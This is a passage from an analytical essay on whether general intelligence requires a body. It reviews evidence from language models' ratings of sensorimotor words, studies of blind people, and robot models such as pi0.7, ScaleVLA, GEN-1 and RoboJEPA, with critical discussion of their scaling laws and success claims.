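This result counts against the view that only a body makes it possible to learn from the results of one's own actions. It is less of a problem for the broader claim that AGI requires a body, since the score does not prove AGI. Scores on interactive tests also depend on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and manages what it keeps in memory, so a headline score can overstate how well the same model would do with a simpler harness. Puzzle environments also lack the slipping, bending and breaking that make physical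 work hard.

### How models and people rate words

If bodies supply knowledge that text lacks, language models should differ most from people on words about sensation and movement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 4,442 English words. It used two existing collections of ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. Seven of the rating scales had no direct link to a sense or body part, including how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. Six covered the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five covered actions with the hands and arms, feet and legs, mouth, torso and head.

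Xu and colleagues gave four models from 2023 nearly the same instructions as the human raters, and ran each model four times. Their one change was to ask how far human beings experience a word through a sense or a movement, because when they asked how far the model did, it replied that it had no body.

The models did best on the scales least related to the body. GPT-4's average ratings had a rank correlation with people's of 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness, where 1 means the two rankings are identical, but only 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hands and arms. Xu and colleagues then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. GPT-4 showed no clear shortfall on the seven non-bodily scales, four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of movement. The other three models fell short on every sense and every kind of movement.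 This standard is fairly lenient. Individual ratings are noisy, so a model that reproduces the average rating can agree with one person better than another person does.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. Xu and colleagues used this difference to estimate what training on images adds. They measured how closely human ratings on each scale tracked ratings for vision, and found that the models trained on images had improved most on the scales closest to vision. Closeness to vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

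The benefit extended beyond sight. GPT-4 agreed with people about touch, and about actions of the hands and arms, slightly more than people agreed with one another. Its largest shortfall was in hearing, and as far as the published information shows, it was trained on images but not on sound. This is the pattern one would expect if the models lacked particular kinds of data, but it isn't conclusive, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images. GPT-3.5 also already had a correlation of 0.90 for pleasantness, which has little to do with vision, so GPT-4 had little room to improve there.

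In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract words such as "justice". They first asked the models for free associations with each word. A person who hears "art" may think of a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. Earlier studies had sorted people's answers into sensory and motor experience, emotion and inner states, social life, and links to other words. The researchers sorted the models' answers in the same way and checked whether each kind of answer came up for the same words as it did with people.

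No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did not do reliably better. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states, although their overall share of sensory and motor answers was close to the human one. The comparison is a little harsh on the models because the human figure averages over many people, and a single person would also fall short of it. But the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people, which suggests a real difference.

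When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models directly how strongly 751 nouns related to 14 dimensions, such as colour, touch, movement and emotion, the best correlation rose to 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. Larger models did better. The researchers also found internal features in Google's Gemma models that corresponded to dimensions such as the sensory and the social. Amplifying those features made the models give more answers of the matching kind. So the models have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do when they answer freely. Part of this difference may come from how developers train models to write, which a body would not obviously change.

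### What people blind from birth know

Studies of people who have never seen help test how much language can convey about a missing sense. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a girl who had been blind from infancy. She used the word "look" sensibly at an early age, and for her it meant exploring with her hands. When someone asked her to "look up", she reached upward, while sighted children in blindfolds tilted their heads. She also knew that other people could look at things from a distance.

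Blind adults know a good deal about colour, and Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which blind people's colour concepts resemble those of sighted people. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), by Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny, found limits to this resemblance. Blind and sighted adults sorted and compared animals by size, shape, texture and colour. The two groups agreed substantially on everything except colour, the feature sighted people find easiest to put into words. If the blind participants had simply remembered descriptions, colour should have been among the features they knew best. Their errors suggested that they were inferring an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

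This is evidence against the idea that a person needs a particular sense to reason about what it reveals. It also suggests that learners gain a lot from inference as well as from repeated statements, which is encouraging for systems that learn from text. But blind people still have bodies. They can feel an animal's fur and walk around a room, so their success does not show that a learner could do without all the senses at once.

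### Missing bodies or missing data

Xu and colleagues give two possible explanations for the models' weakness on words about movement. People may seldom describe their movements in text, leaving the models short of data, or knowledge of movement may depend on having moved. They support the second explanation with evidence that damage to the brain's motor areas impairs people's processing of action words. They conclude that considerable sensory and motor input appears essential for human-like concepts, but allow that partial access, such as images, may be enough to approximate them.

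An experiment on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, favours the first explanation. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained the model further on human ratings of how much people experience words through the senses and movement. After this training, the pattern of similarities among words in the model's ratings was closer to the pattern in people's, with the correlation rising from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also raised the model's agreement with people about movement from 0.105 to 0.345.

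The model probably already had much of the information from text and pictures but had been expressing it badly, since ratings of a couple of thousand words could hardly have taught it what all the other words feel like. But when Wu and colleagues trained the model on similar material in question-and-answer form, its ratings barely improved. If it had acquired a richer general understanding of the senses, the format should have mattered less, so some of the large gain from training on ratings was probably skill at the rating task itself.

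The ratings came from people with bodies, as did most of the text that the models learned from. This shows that the data depend on someone having a body, but not that the learner needs one.

The claim that general intelligence requires a body looks weak for intellectual work. Without bodies, models have learned to keep track of a hidden board, place cities on a rough map, judge the emotional tone of words about as well as people do, and finish software tasks that take a professional days. They lag on sensation and movement, but pictures and human ratings have narrowed that gap. Their free associations also differ from people's, and that difference has not shrunk as models have grown. It may not reflect a lack of intelligence, since an AGI could associate "justice" with different things than people do and still reason well about it.

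The evidence is more compatible with the claim that a body would speed up progress toward AGI. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-3 trained on text equivalent to 20,000 years of human reading, while a child learns from far less language along with constant looking, touching and moving. A body might make learning more efficient. But robot experience is expensive to collect and text is cheap to process, so a system that needed fewer examples would not necessarily reach AGI sooner or at lower cost.

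All these word tests measure knowledge about the body rather than physical skill. A model can rate how much knitting involves the hands without being able to knit. Under Spiegel's definition of AGI, physical skill is the ability that counts, so the relevant evidence has to come from robots.

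## Physical Intelligence's π0.7 and robots built on language models

Many of the most versatile robots now run on networks that began as language models. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network in detail. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, introduced the network in April 2026 to control several kinds of robot arm from instructions in ordinary language. Researchers can use robots like these to test whether language training makes a machine better at physical work. But the claim that robots would bring artificial general intelligence sooner depends on the reverse, that training on robot data improves a model's general reasoning.

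Engineers arrived at the vision-language-action model (VLA) gradually. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes a period from 2018 to 2021 when language and vision models only recognised objects and interpreted requests, while hand-engineered controllers moved the robot. In a VLA, trained networks handle every step from the request to the movement.

### From an instruction to a movement

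A VLA starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures and text from the web. An image encoder turns each camera picture into a series of tokens, which the network processes together with the words of the instruction. π0.7 starts from Gemma3, an open Google model with four billion parameters. It receives pictures from up to four cameras, up to six past frames from each at one-second intervals, and the positions of the robot's joints.

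The network also needs a way to output movements, and one option is to treat them like text. If an engineer divides each joint's range into 256 numbered intervals, a command becomes a string of numbers that the model can learn to predict as it predicts words. But two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, need 14 numbers per command, or 700 for one second of movement at 50 commands a second. FAST, a method from January 2025, compresses these long sequences into fewer tokens, and Physical Intelligence says it made training five times faster.

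The other option, flow matching, generates a whole stretch of movement at once, much as image generators make a picture out of random noise. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, who published a much larger VLA in November, write the training objective as

A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

L = E ‖v(A_τ, τ | Z, s, e) − (A − ε)‖²

Here A is a chunk of movement from a demonstration, written as a list of numbers, and ε is a list of random numbers of the same length. As τ runs from 0 to 1, the mixture A_τ changes from pure noise to the demonstrated movement. The network's output v depends on the mixture, τ, the features Z that the vision-language model has extracted from the pictures and the instruction, the robot's current state s, and which robot it is, e. The target A − ε is the direction that leads straight from the noise to the demonstration. E is the average over many demonstrations, noise samples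 and values of τ, and training minimizes the average squared error L.

To produce a movement, the robot's computer starts with fresh noise, uses the network to calculate which way to adjust it, takes a small step in that direction and repeats. π0.7 uses five steps and ScaleVLA uses four.

The noise helps when there is more than one good way to do something. Suppose half the demonstrations steer a gripper to the left of a cup and half to the right. A network trained to predict the movement directly by minimizing squared error would output the average and hit the cup. In flow matching, a starting value slightly to one side drifts further to that side as the steps proceed, so the gripper avoids the cup.

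π0.7 combines both methods. During training, the vision-language model learns to predict FAST tokens, while a smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, learns to generate movements by flow matching. The action expert reads the internal activity of the vision-language model, but its errors do not change the larger model's parameters. Once training is over, only the action expert produces movements.

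π0.7 generates commands in chunks of 50, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new chunk based on newer pictures. The arm keeps moving during the 38 to 127 milliseconds the network needs to compute a chunk, so Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training. Brooks built the same loop of sensing and acting into Allen, using a few hand-written rules instead of a trained network of five billion parameters.

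### Labels and generated pictures

Good demonstrations take a lot of work to collect because a person has to steer the robot through each one. So Ai and colleagues also trained π0.7 on failed attempts, clumsy demonstrations, recordings of robots controlled by earlier models, and videos of people. A network that imitated all of this without distinguishing good technique from bad would average the two.

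Physical Intelligence dealt with this by labelling the recordings. A typical label gives the task (peel vegetables), the current step (pick up the peeler), the length of the recording (8,000 time steps, or 160 seconds at 50 steps a second), a quality score from 1 to 5, whether the robot made a mistake, and how the commands control the arm. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the range in the training data. For some dexterous tasks, the software also compares the movements the network would make with and without the labels, and exaggerates the difference.

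To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained eight models on recordings of laundry folding. They used the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the data, or all of it, each with and without labels. As they added worse data, performance kept improving with labels but could decline without them.

Words can also leave out details such as how to grip a fridge handle. To supply these, a second network generates images of what the cameras should see when the current step is complete. This network is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, and is based on BAGEL, an image generator with 14 billion parameters. It generates new images whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed, which takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end graphics processors. The action model then only has to predict the movement that leads from the current images to the generated ones. This is so much easier that Ai and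 colleagues included generated images in only a quarter of the training examples.

### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar robot

On tasks it had trained on, such as making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, π0.7 roughly matched earlier Physical Intelligence models that each specialised in one task. The more interesting tests are zero-shot, meaning the model had no demonstrations of the task on that robot.

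In one test, π0.7 had to fold a T-shirt with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are heavy and hard to steer precisely. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data on a smaller, lighter robot and none on the UR5e. π0.7 completed the fold in 80% of attempts. Operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 lowered the UR5e's grippers vertically, which suits the bigger arms better.

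For comparison, Ai and colleagues asked ten of the company's most experienced operators to fold a shirt by remote control with the UR5e, which none of them had done before. They had three attempts each, with no practice, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. No whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, so the count or the averaging must differ slightly from the description. With so few attempts, the operators' underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. They were also new to the task and using awkward equipment, so their results are weak evidence of how π0.7 compares with a person folding a shirt by hand.

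Still, this is a real case of transfer. The model was trained on data of the UR5e doing other tasks and of other robots folding shirts, and it combined the two. Across the experiments, success rates were often above 90% for familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot.

### How new was the air fryer?

The best-known example is less clear-cut. Ai and colleagues wanted the robot to open an air fryer, pick up a sweet potato, put it in the basket and close the fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. In Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the robot is first told only to load the sweet potato. After a few false starts, it completes only part of the task.

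The robot did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used these coaching sessions to train a separate model to give the instructions, and the robot performed about as well with that model as with a live coach. No one had to steer the arms at any stage, but people had still supplied the plan.

In a TechCrunch article republished as BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a company researcher recalled that a success rate rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour of rewording the instructions. If that anecdote is representative, the model could already make the necessary movements but had difficulty connecting them to the request.

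Physical Intelligence searched the training data for the source of the skill and found two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus material from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company called these episodes quite different from the test and compared π0.7's behaviour to a language model combining pieces of text. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reported that the DROID clip shows a robot arm opening an air-fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. Together, the clip and the recordings of closing cover nearly every step of the task, with a bottle in place of the sweet potato.

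The clip involved a different robot, object and kitchen, so π0.7 was not just replaying a recording. But its presence in the training data weakens the claim that the robot worked out a new appliance from unrelated skills. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data they can't say for certain which tasks are new. They reply that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that the practical benefit is the same either way. That is true for users, but how different the pieces were matters to the question of whether robots are acquiring general intelligence. Retraining the model without the air-fryer clips and repeating the test would help to answer that question.

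A less famous experiment is better evidence of recombination. The training data contained many recordings of robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but Physical Intelligence had collected none of the reverse. In such cases, earlier models tended to ignore the instruction and repeat the movement from training. π0.7 could move the food from the microwave to the fridge, although it needed the generated pictures. Because the training data favoured the wrong movement, a close match in the data is a less likely explanation for this result.

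### Tests outside the company

Physical Intelligence mostly compared π0.7 with its own earlier models. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) points out that robotics has no widely accepted tests, so outsiders have difficulty checking the company's claims. Two projects are trying to change this. In RoboArena, evaluators at several universities compare pairs of models on real robots without knowing which is which. RoboChallenge lets outside teams run their models on robots that it hosts. In both projects, someone other than the developer does the scoring. This matters because half an hour of rewording can apparently turn failure into success.

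Other researchers have tested π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7 whose code is public. Yu and colleagues compared its vision-language model with two others on a real two-armed robot, giving all three a new action module and the same demonstrations. One arm had to pick up a phone charger and pass it to the other arm to plug into a power strip. With the charger near its usual training position, the π0.5 version succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. When the researchers moved or turned the charger, or moved the power strip, it succeeded in 7 of 15. Their own system, ScaleVLA, succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with the charger near its usual position and 8 of 15 with the changes.

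In DexJoCo, a simulated test with two dexterous hands, the published average for π0.5 is 10.1%. The test is hard for a model from a company whose own robots use simple grippers. Several ScaleVLA researchers also work for Galbot, a robot company with a competing product. But the charger results match a common experience in robotics, that changing the layout by a few centimetres can make a seemingly reliable skill fail.

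Physical Intelligence also assumes that most users of its commercial service will need their own training data. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), the company invites customers to upload recordings from their robots and use them to fine-tune its models (train them further) for a particular job. The company says its latest model needs less data for this than before. That is useful progress, but still some way from a robot that can do any task on request.

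### What robots gain from language models

In 2023 Google's PaLM-E used a language model to plan a robot's actions from sensor readings as well as text. RT-2, from the same year, directly output the robot's movements as tokens, with the aim of applying knowledge from the web to robot control. Both were built in the hope that a network that had learned about the world from text and pictures would need less practice with a robot.

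ScaleVLA is a recent and fairly direct test of that hope. Yu and colleagues took vision-language models of different sizes, froze their parameters, and attached to each an action module with the same design and starting values. They then trained only the action modules, on the same demonstrations. The largest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, has 552 billion parameters. On one set of simulated tabletop tasks, LIBERO-Goal, the success rates were:

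| Size of vision-language model | 5 demonstrations per task | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 39.4% | 55.0% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| 8 billion | 60.6% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 88.6% |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 95.2% |
| 552 billion | 77.4% | 87.8% | 97.6% | 95.4% |

The largest model did slightly better with ten demonstrations per task than the smallest did with fifty. Its advantage shrank with more demonstrations, as one would expect if general knowledge can substitute for some robot practice.

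Size had a less regular effect in other tests. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, models from 2 to 32 billion parameters all scored between 22% and 26% with 30 demonstrations per task, while the largest, the DeepSeek model, scored 30.7%. Part of its advantage may come from more detailed input rather than size, because it received 568 tokens for each observation and the others received 212. When Yu and colleagues altered the objects and scenes in LIBERO, one 32-billion-parameter model scored 22.8%, while the 2-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 29.3%.

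In the charger test, ScaleVLA succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, while the version with a 2-billion-parameter model and no robot pretraining succeeded in 4. But the π0.5 version, whose much smaller vision-language model had trained on a large amount of robot data, succeeded in 8, and a difference of one success in ten attempts is no evidence that ScaleVLA was better. For this kind of work, robot data and broad pretraining seem to be partial substitutes for each other.

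*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports trials in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, operated two real robot arms without a separate robot controller. It stacked towel rolls into a pyramid, put flowers in a vase and folded a T-shirt into a square. The researchers ran each of these tabletop tasks only once or twice, so the results show that the model can do them but not how reliably.

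In larger tests, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) found that Astra was good at correcting which object a robot should go for and at setting up a grasp, but had trouble coordinating the fingers of a robot hand. When Astra shared control with π0.5, the pair succeeded in 48% of attempts on part of the RoboDojo benchmark. Astra was much better at navigation, following spoken-style route instructions correctly 92% of the time, though it took long detours when it had to search for an object. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports a similar pattern of strong task understanding and weak precise control in other evaluations. Astra is also slow, because it reasons before it acts. ScaleVLA avoids this delay by using the language model's internal features without generating text, and produces each chunk of movement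 in about a fifth of a second on four processors.

Language training helps robots most when it is closely connected to action. Researchers often train models to answer questions about robot tasks in the hope of improving control, but *RoboAlign* (2026) reports that better answers do not reliably lead to better movements. Its method has the model reason and then output a movement, and uses reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that leads to an accurate movement.

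### What language models gain from robots

Evidence in the other direction is mostly about how to avoid damaging the model's existing abilities. When engineers fine-tune a vision-language model on robot recordings, it often gets worse at reasoning and at understanding pictures, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, attribute it to the difference between web data and robot data. A network that has learned from web pages now has to output motor commands, and the changes that make it better at this overwrite some of what it knew.

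Their solution is to describe the movements in ordinary language, so that the robot data look more like the text the model already handles. In more than 800 trials on real robots, and in tests with questions about pictures, the model kept its core abilities and could follow instructions in several languages. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, also write movements as text. They add a second image encoder so that the model can combine its original visual features with ones adapted to the robot, and they mix robot data with ordinary tasks involving pictures and language.

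π0.7 protects its vision-language model by blocking the errors of the action expert, and its training data include questions about pictures and plain text. ScaleVLA goes furthest, since freezing the language model makes forgetting impossible. It also makes learning impossible. However much robot data Yu and colleagues added, the DeepSeek model would reason exactly as well as before.

These methods aim only to preserve a model's general reasoning. None of this work shows that robot data made a model better at mathematics, programming or unfamiliar problems. An isolated positive result may exist, but a claim about speed needs more evidence than that. π0.7 could have gained something, because robot recordings did change its vision-language model through the FAST tokens. Ai and colleagues measured how well it controlled robots, but not whether it reasoned better than the Gemma3 model it started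 from.

A proper test would train two copies of the same model further at equal cost, one with robot data in the mix and the other with more text, pictures and video. Both would then take the same general tests. If the copy trained with robot data did better on problems unrelated to robots, that would be the first solid support for the speed claim. If it improved only on questions about grasping and stacking, the result would support only a contribution claim, though a useful one.

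Supporters of the robot route can fairly reply that nobody has tried this with enough data. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0, the first model in the series, trained on about 10,000 hours of the company's own recordings plus a public collection. The company's recordings amount to around 14 months of continuous operation, very little next to the text that language models train on. Some benefits also appear only when the data are varied enough. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that videos of people helped a robot model only after it had trained on a wide enough range of scenes, tasks and robots. After that training, the videos nearly doubled performance in situations that only the videos had shown.

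General reasoning might have a similar threshold, and larger collections of recorded physical work, such as the one Generalist AI is using to look for scaling laws, may eventually reveal it. But the benefit that Kareer and colleagues found was to robots. Meanwhile, language models keep improving without such data, and each improvement gives the next robot a better starting point.

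## Generalist AI's models trained on recorded physical work

Generalist AI, a start-up in San Mateo, California, is betting that robots can learn from recordings of physical work as language models learned from text. It trains nearly its whole network on physical work from the start, whereas Physical Intelligence adds robot data to a network that has already learned from the web. Generalist released GEN-0 in November 2025, GEN-1 in April 2026 and GEN-1.5 in August 2026. It describes its goal as "physical AGI", by which it means roughly a robot that can do whole categories of unfamiliar work, quickly and reliably, with no data for the specific task.

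If training models on recorded physical work succeeds, robots will become much more useful. There is less evidence on whether that would also bring general intelligence closer.

### Recording work without robots

Most robot data used to come from teleoperation (steering a robot by remote control), which is slow and ties up a robot for every person collecting data. Generalist instead has people wear cheap devices while they do ordinary work in homes, warehouses, factories and bakeries. For some recordings, they hold a pair of grippers that open and close like a robot's. Each recording includes video, other sensor readings and the path of the movements, so a network can learn to predict the next movement from what came before.

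According to Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, GEN-0 trained on 270,000 hours of recordings, and the collection was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. GEN-1 trained on over 500,000 hours. Physical Intelligence's first model trained on about 10,000 hours of the company's own recordings.

After this pretraining, engineers adapt the network to a particular job, a stage called post-training. GEN-1's pretraining data included no robot data, so the network had to adapt to both the job and the robot using about an hour of robot data per task.

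Generalist (2026) reports that about 99% of GEN-1's parameters started out untrained, and calls training on pictures and text a "crutch" for a field short of robot data. GEN-1 therefore probably depends much less on web data than π0.7 does, which makes it a cleaner test of what training on physical data alone can achieve.

### A scaling law for movements

To measure the value of more recordings, Generalist pretrained copies of GEN-0 on different amounts of data and then post-trained each copy on the same 16 sets of tasks. The error on a given set of tasks followed a power law:

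L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the pretraining data, and L is the post-trained model's error in predicting the next movement on unseen examples. The company fits two constants, D_c and α, to its results. D_c is the amount of data at which the error would equal 1, and α sets how fast the error falls as data are added. If α were 0.28, the exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text, halving the error would take about twelve times as many recordings. The text of the announcement gives no value for α, so readers cannot work out from it how much more data further progress would take.

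The formula also lacks the constant E that Hoffmann and colleagues included for error that no amount of data removes, so taken literally it predicts that the error will fall to zero. That can't be right, because two competent people fold the same shirt differently and no model could predict exactly what each will do. The law may still hold over the range Generalist measured, but the company also uses it to forecast a model's performance on handling clothes after training on a billion recorded sequences.

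The results also depended on model size. A version with one billion parameters stopped improving early as the data increased, while versions with six and seven billion kept improving. Researchers have seen language models stall in a similar way, but at around ten million parameters. Generalist connects this difference to Moravec's paradox, since perception and dexterity seem to need a bigger network than language does. That is a reasonable guess, but the two kinds of model differ in many other ways, including how much information each second of video contains.

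### Whether lower error means better work

Prediction error is an imperfect guide to whether a robot will complete a task such as folding a box. In the earlier example of a gripper steered past either side of a cup, suppose that each path is one unit from the middle. A model that always predicts the middle has a squared error of 1. A model that picks a side at random has a squared error of 0 when it matches the demonstration and 4 when it does not, which averages 2. The first model has half the average error, even though it always hits the cup and the second never does.

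Generalist guards against this with a second measure, which penalises movements unlike the demonstrated ones. It also compared the models on real robots, using evaluators who did not know which model they were watching. More pretraining data led to higher average success, even when post-training used only 5.6 hours of recordings.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment in more detail. The electronics company Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of recordings made with handheld grippers. An AI model labelled all of them in about two weeks by describing how the scene changed in each short clip. Unlike GEN-1, Xiaomi's robot model started from a vision-language model.

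For the scaling tests, Guo and colleagues had only enough computing power to use about 20,000 hours. They pretrained a model with five billion parameters on an eighth, a quarter, a half or all of that data, then post-trained each version in the same way. The robots had to put away shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa in places they had never seen. With more data, prediction error fell and success rose:

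| Pretraining recordings | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

This is good evidence that recordings of people help robots, but much weaker evidence about how far the trend will go, because Guo and colleagues did not fit a law to it. If every further doubling of the data added six percentage points, as the last one did, the success rate would reach 99% at about 320,000 hours. If every doubling instead cut the failure rate by about a fifth, which fits the last doubling equally well, reaching 99% would take over 600 million hours.

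Larger models also did better, with success rising from 61% at about two billion parameters to 79% at ten billion. But model size affected prediction error less than the amount of data did, and Guo and colleagues concluded that data were the main bottleneck. This is consistent with Generalist's finding about small models, since a small network is less likely to run out of capacity when trained on 20,000 hours of data than on 270,000.

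### Predicting the scene instead of the movement

Meta's RoboJEPA (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is a world model, which predicts the results of movements but does not choose them. To control a robot, software first turns the camera pictures into lists of numbers that summarise the scene. The robot's computer then uses the model to predict the results of many possible series of movements, and picks the series whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. The robot makes the first movement, and the computer plans again.

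The researchers trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on public recordings from 12 kinds of robot. The recordings contained about 6,700 hours of movement. The best error at each level of computation followed this law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, L is the error in predicting the next nine steps, and E is the floor the error approaches. A, α and γ set the shape of the curve. With an ordinary power law, every tenfold increase in C removes the same share of the error above the floor, but here γ makes that share grow.

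On recordings from a real robot arm, the fitted values were E = 0.218, A = 7.96 × 10⁻¹⁹, α = 1.91 and γ = 0.02308. The formula gives an error of about 0.29 at 10²⁰ operations and about 0.23 at 10²², where nearly all of the error is the floor, E. Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models have almost exhausted the present data and training budget. They fitted these values using models of up to two billion parameters and then predicted the errors of the models with four and eight billion, which is a stronger test than checking the fit to the original data. The predictions were off by 0.0006, compared with 0.0020 for an ordinary power law.

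Models with lower error performed better on simple simulated tasks, such as reaching for a position. On a task that required reaching around an obstacle, lower error was only weakly linked to better performance, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. The researchers had trained the models to predict only two steps ahead from their own predictions, but the task required planning much further ahead. When they extended this training to ten steps, the larger models did better and the floor E also fell. The floor therefore depends partly on the training method and is not a fixed limit on what a model can learn about the physical world.

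On a real robot, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27%. Lower prediction error has generally led to better physical work when the predictions resembled those the task required.

### From 64% to 99%

GEN-1's best-known result is a rise in average success from 64% to 99%. The averages match three tasks for which Generalist published separate figures:

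| Task | Without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0. The company chose the tasks and reported the results itself, and it acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. More data only partly explains the improvement, because GEN-1 also had better training methods, reinforcement learning and human guidance. The announcement does not separate the effects of these changes.

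Generalist also reports long stretches of work without human help, including runs of 86 T-shirts, over 200 boxes and over 1,800 packs of blocks. If every attempt had an independent 99% chance of success, a run of 200 would happen about 13% of the time, and a run of 1,800 almost never. The robot must therefore either pack blocks with more than 99% reliability or correct its own mistakes before anyone steps in.

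Even a 99% success rate is less impressive for long jobs. If a job has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a robot would finish a 50-step job about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To finish it 99% of the time, the robot could fail only about once in 5,000 steps. If a robot with a 99% success rate per step corrected nine out of ten of its own mistakes, its rate would rise to 99.9%, and it would finish the 50-step job about 95% of the time. GEN-1's reported ability to recover, for example by setting down a badly held washer and gripping it again, may therefore matter more than another fraction of a per cent on each step.

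No outside group has confirmed Generalist AI's figures. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) repeats them, attributes them to the company and mentions no independent test. Zholus and colleagues have released their models and code, and Xiaomi has promised to do the same, so other laboratories will find those results easier to check than Generalist AI's.

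### Learning from one demonstration

GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Its memory holds 30 seconds of video, movement and other readings. An operator puts the demonstration into this memory, and the model continues from it much as a language model continues a pattern in its prompt. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% across ten tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet.

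Brief training raised the average to 83%. For each task, the engineers used five minutes of recordings, or about 50 demonstrations, and adjusted the model's parameters ten times. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of adjustments. The ten adjustments changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model already had most of the skill and needed only a slight change to use it.

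The 83% that Generalist AI reports does not mean that GEN-1.5 is worse than GEN-1. According to the company, the newer model had far less practice at each task and was tested on different tasks, which were simple and short. The company also says that skills learned from a single demonstration are more brittle than trained ones.

The model's most interesting behaviour is improvisation. After training on demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it could also sweep with a banana. When it had a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched the descriptions of about 1.9 million scenes in its training data and found nothing very similar. This is some evidence that the behaviour was new, but the search could have missed things that nobody described, and the π0.7 air fryer case shows how much a close precedent in the training data can matter.

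### Fifty-seven years of experience

GEN-1's 500,000 hours of recorded work amount to about 57 years of continuous experience. A five-year-old who has been awake 12 hours a day has had about 22,000 waking hours, less than a twentieth as much, and spent much of that time doing nothing with their hands. Yet the child can do many different things in unfamiliar houses that no robot does reliably.

This counts against the idea that physical experience automatically makes learning efficient. Children learn efficiently, but something other than the kind of data they get must explain much of the difference. One possible explanation is evolution, since a child is born with a brain already adapted to controlling a body. If so, pretraining stands in for part of evolution as well as childhood, and it is fairer to compare a person learning a new task with GEN-1.5 learning one from five minutes of recordings.

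Supporters of embodiment also reply that a child chooses what to touch and sees what happens, while a network in pretraining only receives recordings of what other people did. The network is a little like the passive kitten in Held and Hein's gondola. It might learn more from half a million hours of a robot's own experiments, but nobody has collected them, and doing so would incur the cost that wearable devices avoid.

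### Brooks and the missing sense of touch

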